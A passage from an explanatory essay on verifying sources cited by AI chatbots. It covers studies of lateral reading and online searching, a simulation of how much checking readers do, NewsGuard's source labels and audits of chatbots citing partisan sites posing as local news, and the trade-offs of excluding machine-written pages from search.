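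Software can still help people choose which claims to check. Abbas and colleagues intended their detector of citations added from memory for this, but they report that it is not yet accurate enough to use.

### Does lateral reading still work?

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar page quickly and open other tabs to find out what other people say about it, a practice called lateral reading. They also look through a whole page of search results before choosing a link.

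Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, tested both habits in two experiments with 5,387 participants. In the first experiment, each person rated the scientific validity of one of nine social media posts on climate change, Covid-19 or health, and could leave the page to search. One group first saw a pop-up recommending the fact-checkers' techniques, and people in another could double their £0.70 fee by answering correctly. The tips and the money both led more people to use the techniques. The money improved accuracy overall, while the tips improved it only when people didn't know the source. That is encouraging for AI citations, many of which link to unfamiliar websites.

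A longer course had modest effects on students' habits. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, 136 students received lessons and 94 did not. Students rated how often they did certain checks, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The taught group's average for finding out who publishes a website rose from 3.01 to 3.53, while the other group's rose from 2.76 to 2.97. The taught group's average for checking information with another source barely changed, from 3.82 to 3.81. Because students reported their own habits, they may have overstated them.

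Searching for the claim itself can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged some participants to search online first. The table covers only the articles that professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading.

| Experiment | Ratings collected | Increase in the share who called a false article true |
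|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of publication, separate groups | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| Within 48 hours, same people before and after searching | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| Three to six months after publication, before and after | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| Articles on Covid-19 within 72 hours, before and after | 772 | 6.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. In the fifth experiment, which recorded people's Google results, searching increased belief in false articles mainly among those who received lower-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues attribute this effect to data voids.

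These findings are compatible with the benefits of lateral reading. Searching for a claim tends to turn up pages that repeat it, as it did for the participants who looked up animals that recognise themselves in mirrors. Lateral readers instead investigate the source, including who runs the site and how they know what they claim. A reader of the bixonimania preprint could have learned more by searching for its funder, the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation", than by reading pages about the disease.

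Nobody seems to have tested lateral reading when models wrote many of the other pages. It should still work fairly well when the reader looks for something a stranger would find hard to create, such as the hospital's own page for a named doctor or a journal's retraction notice. A signed provenance record could also help where a publisher provides one. Lateral reading is much weaker when the reader just looks for other pages that agree, or for reviews that call a site trustworthy, because a model can write those too.

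Switching from a chatbot to a search engine isn't necessarily safer either. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which chatbots failed less often than search results. The test used a different standard for each. A search failed when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, while a chatbot could fail by not challenging a false premise in the question. Chatbots can also coach readers to investigate sources. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) tested one that did this for health questions, alongside a deliberately biased AI overview. The chatbot had no access to people's search results, so they had to tell it what they had found.

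### Deciding which answers to check

Few readers will investigate every source, so it matters which ones they choose. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates 200 people who each see 50 lists of ten answers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Each simulated person accepts, checks or discards an answer depending on how much a mistake would matter, how reliable that kind of source has been so far, and how much effort the person has left. Each check uses some effort, which partly recovers before the next list.

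| Simulated reader | Answers checked | False answers accepted on medicine and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 17.1% |
| Has limited effort | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Has limited effort and doesn't learn which sources are reliable | 35.8% | 13.3% |
| Has unlimited effort | 70.2% | 5.1% |

Checking more helped the simulated readers much more than learning which kinds of source to trust. Zerhoudi says limited effort achieved 94% of the benefit of unlimited effort with about half the checking. In the published figures, the benefit was only 41% as large, because the share of false answers accepted fell by 4.9 points with limited effort and 12.0 points with unlimited effort. For casual explanations, where little was at stake, the readers rarely checked and accepted as many false answers as before.

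The simulation's results mostly follow from its assumptions. Zerhoudi assumes that readers who check an answer judge its truth correctly 80% of the time and identify its author correctly 92% of the time, which is far better than most people do in experiments. The simulated readers with limited effort check about a third of answers, whereas people in the Pew study clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. The results support the sensible advice to save checking for medicine and money, but they don't predict how much real readers would gain.

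### Labels on sources

A label beside each citation could save readers some of that effort. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, has a score of 15 out of 100. The extension covers more than 13,000 news and information sites and costs $4.95 a month.

NewsGuard analysts then audited seven chatbots before the US midterm elections to see whether they cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named. The share of answers citing at least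 one partisan site ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, but the figures imply only 24 answers per chatbot, so most differences between chatbots ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

NewsGuard sells a product that addresses the problem it measured. It also built the prompts around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, so its 48.2% figure probably overstates how often these sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard linked this difference to the left-leaning networks publishing more.

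NPR's own test a month later supports the main finding. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House of Representatives races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 test answers, about half of the total. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

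Neither test established that models wrote the articles. Labels suit the problem the tests do show, because the deception concerns who runs the site, and one rating can cover every page on it. Labels would help less with the machine-written pages in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, because most came from rarely cited sites that raters may never reach. A single rating for a site such as Reddit is also a poor guide to any one post.

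### What it costs to exclude machine-written pages

A search system could go further than labels and refuse to cite some pages. NewsGuard now offers its own chatbot, which answers only from the news sources it rates as generally reliable, about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 it has rated. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a selected collection gives a service sources it can trust but can't cover every question.

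Excluding pages because a model wrote them would be a less accurate filter. Suppose a system can draw on 800 human-written pages and 200 machine-written ones, and 40 pages in each group make false claims. Excluding every machine-written page would reduce the share of pages with false claims from 8% to 5%, but it would remove 160 accurate pages along with 40 false ones. A real detector would also miss some machine-written pages and flag some human ones.

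The loss would matter little on subjects with many good sources, but a lot if one of the 160 pages were the only English version of a Finnish health agency's advice. Publishers who disclose that they used a model would also be the easiest to exclude under the rule, so others would learn not to disclose it.

When a page is machine written, search systems could instead look for the evidence behind its claims before citing it. The pharmacist's leaflet would pass this check because the system could find the trial report and a hospital that takes responsibility for the figures, while the velmora article would fail because there was no trial.
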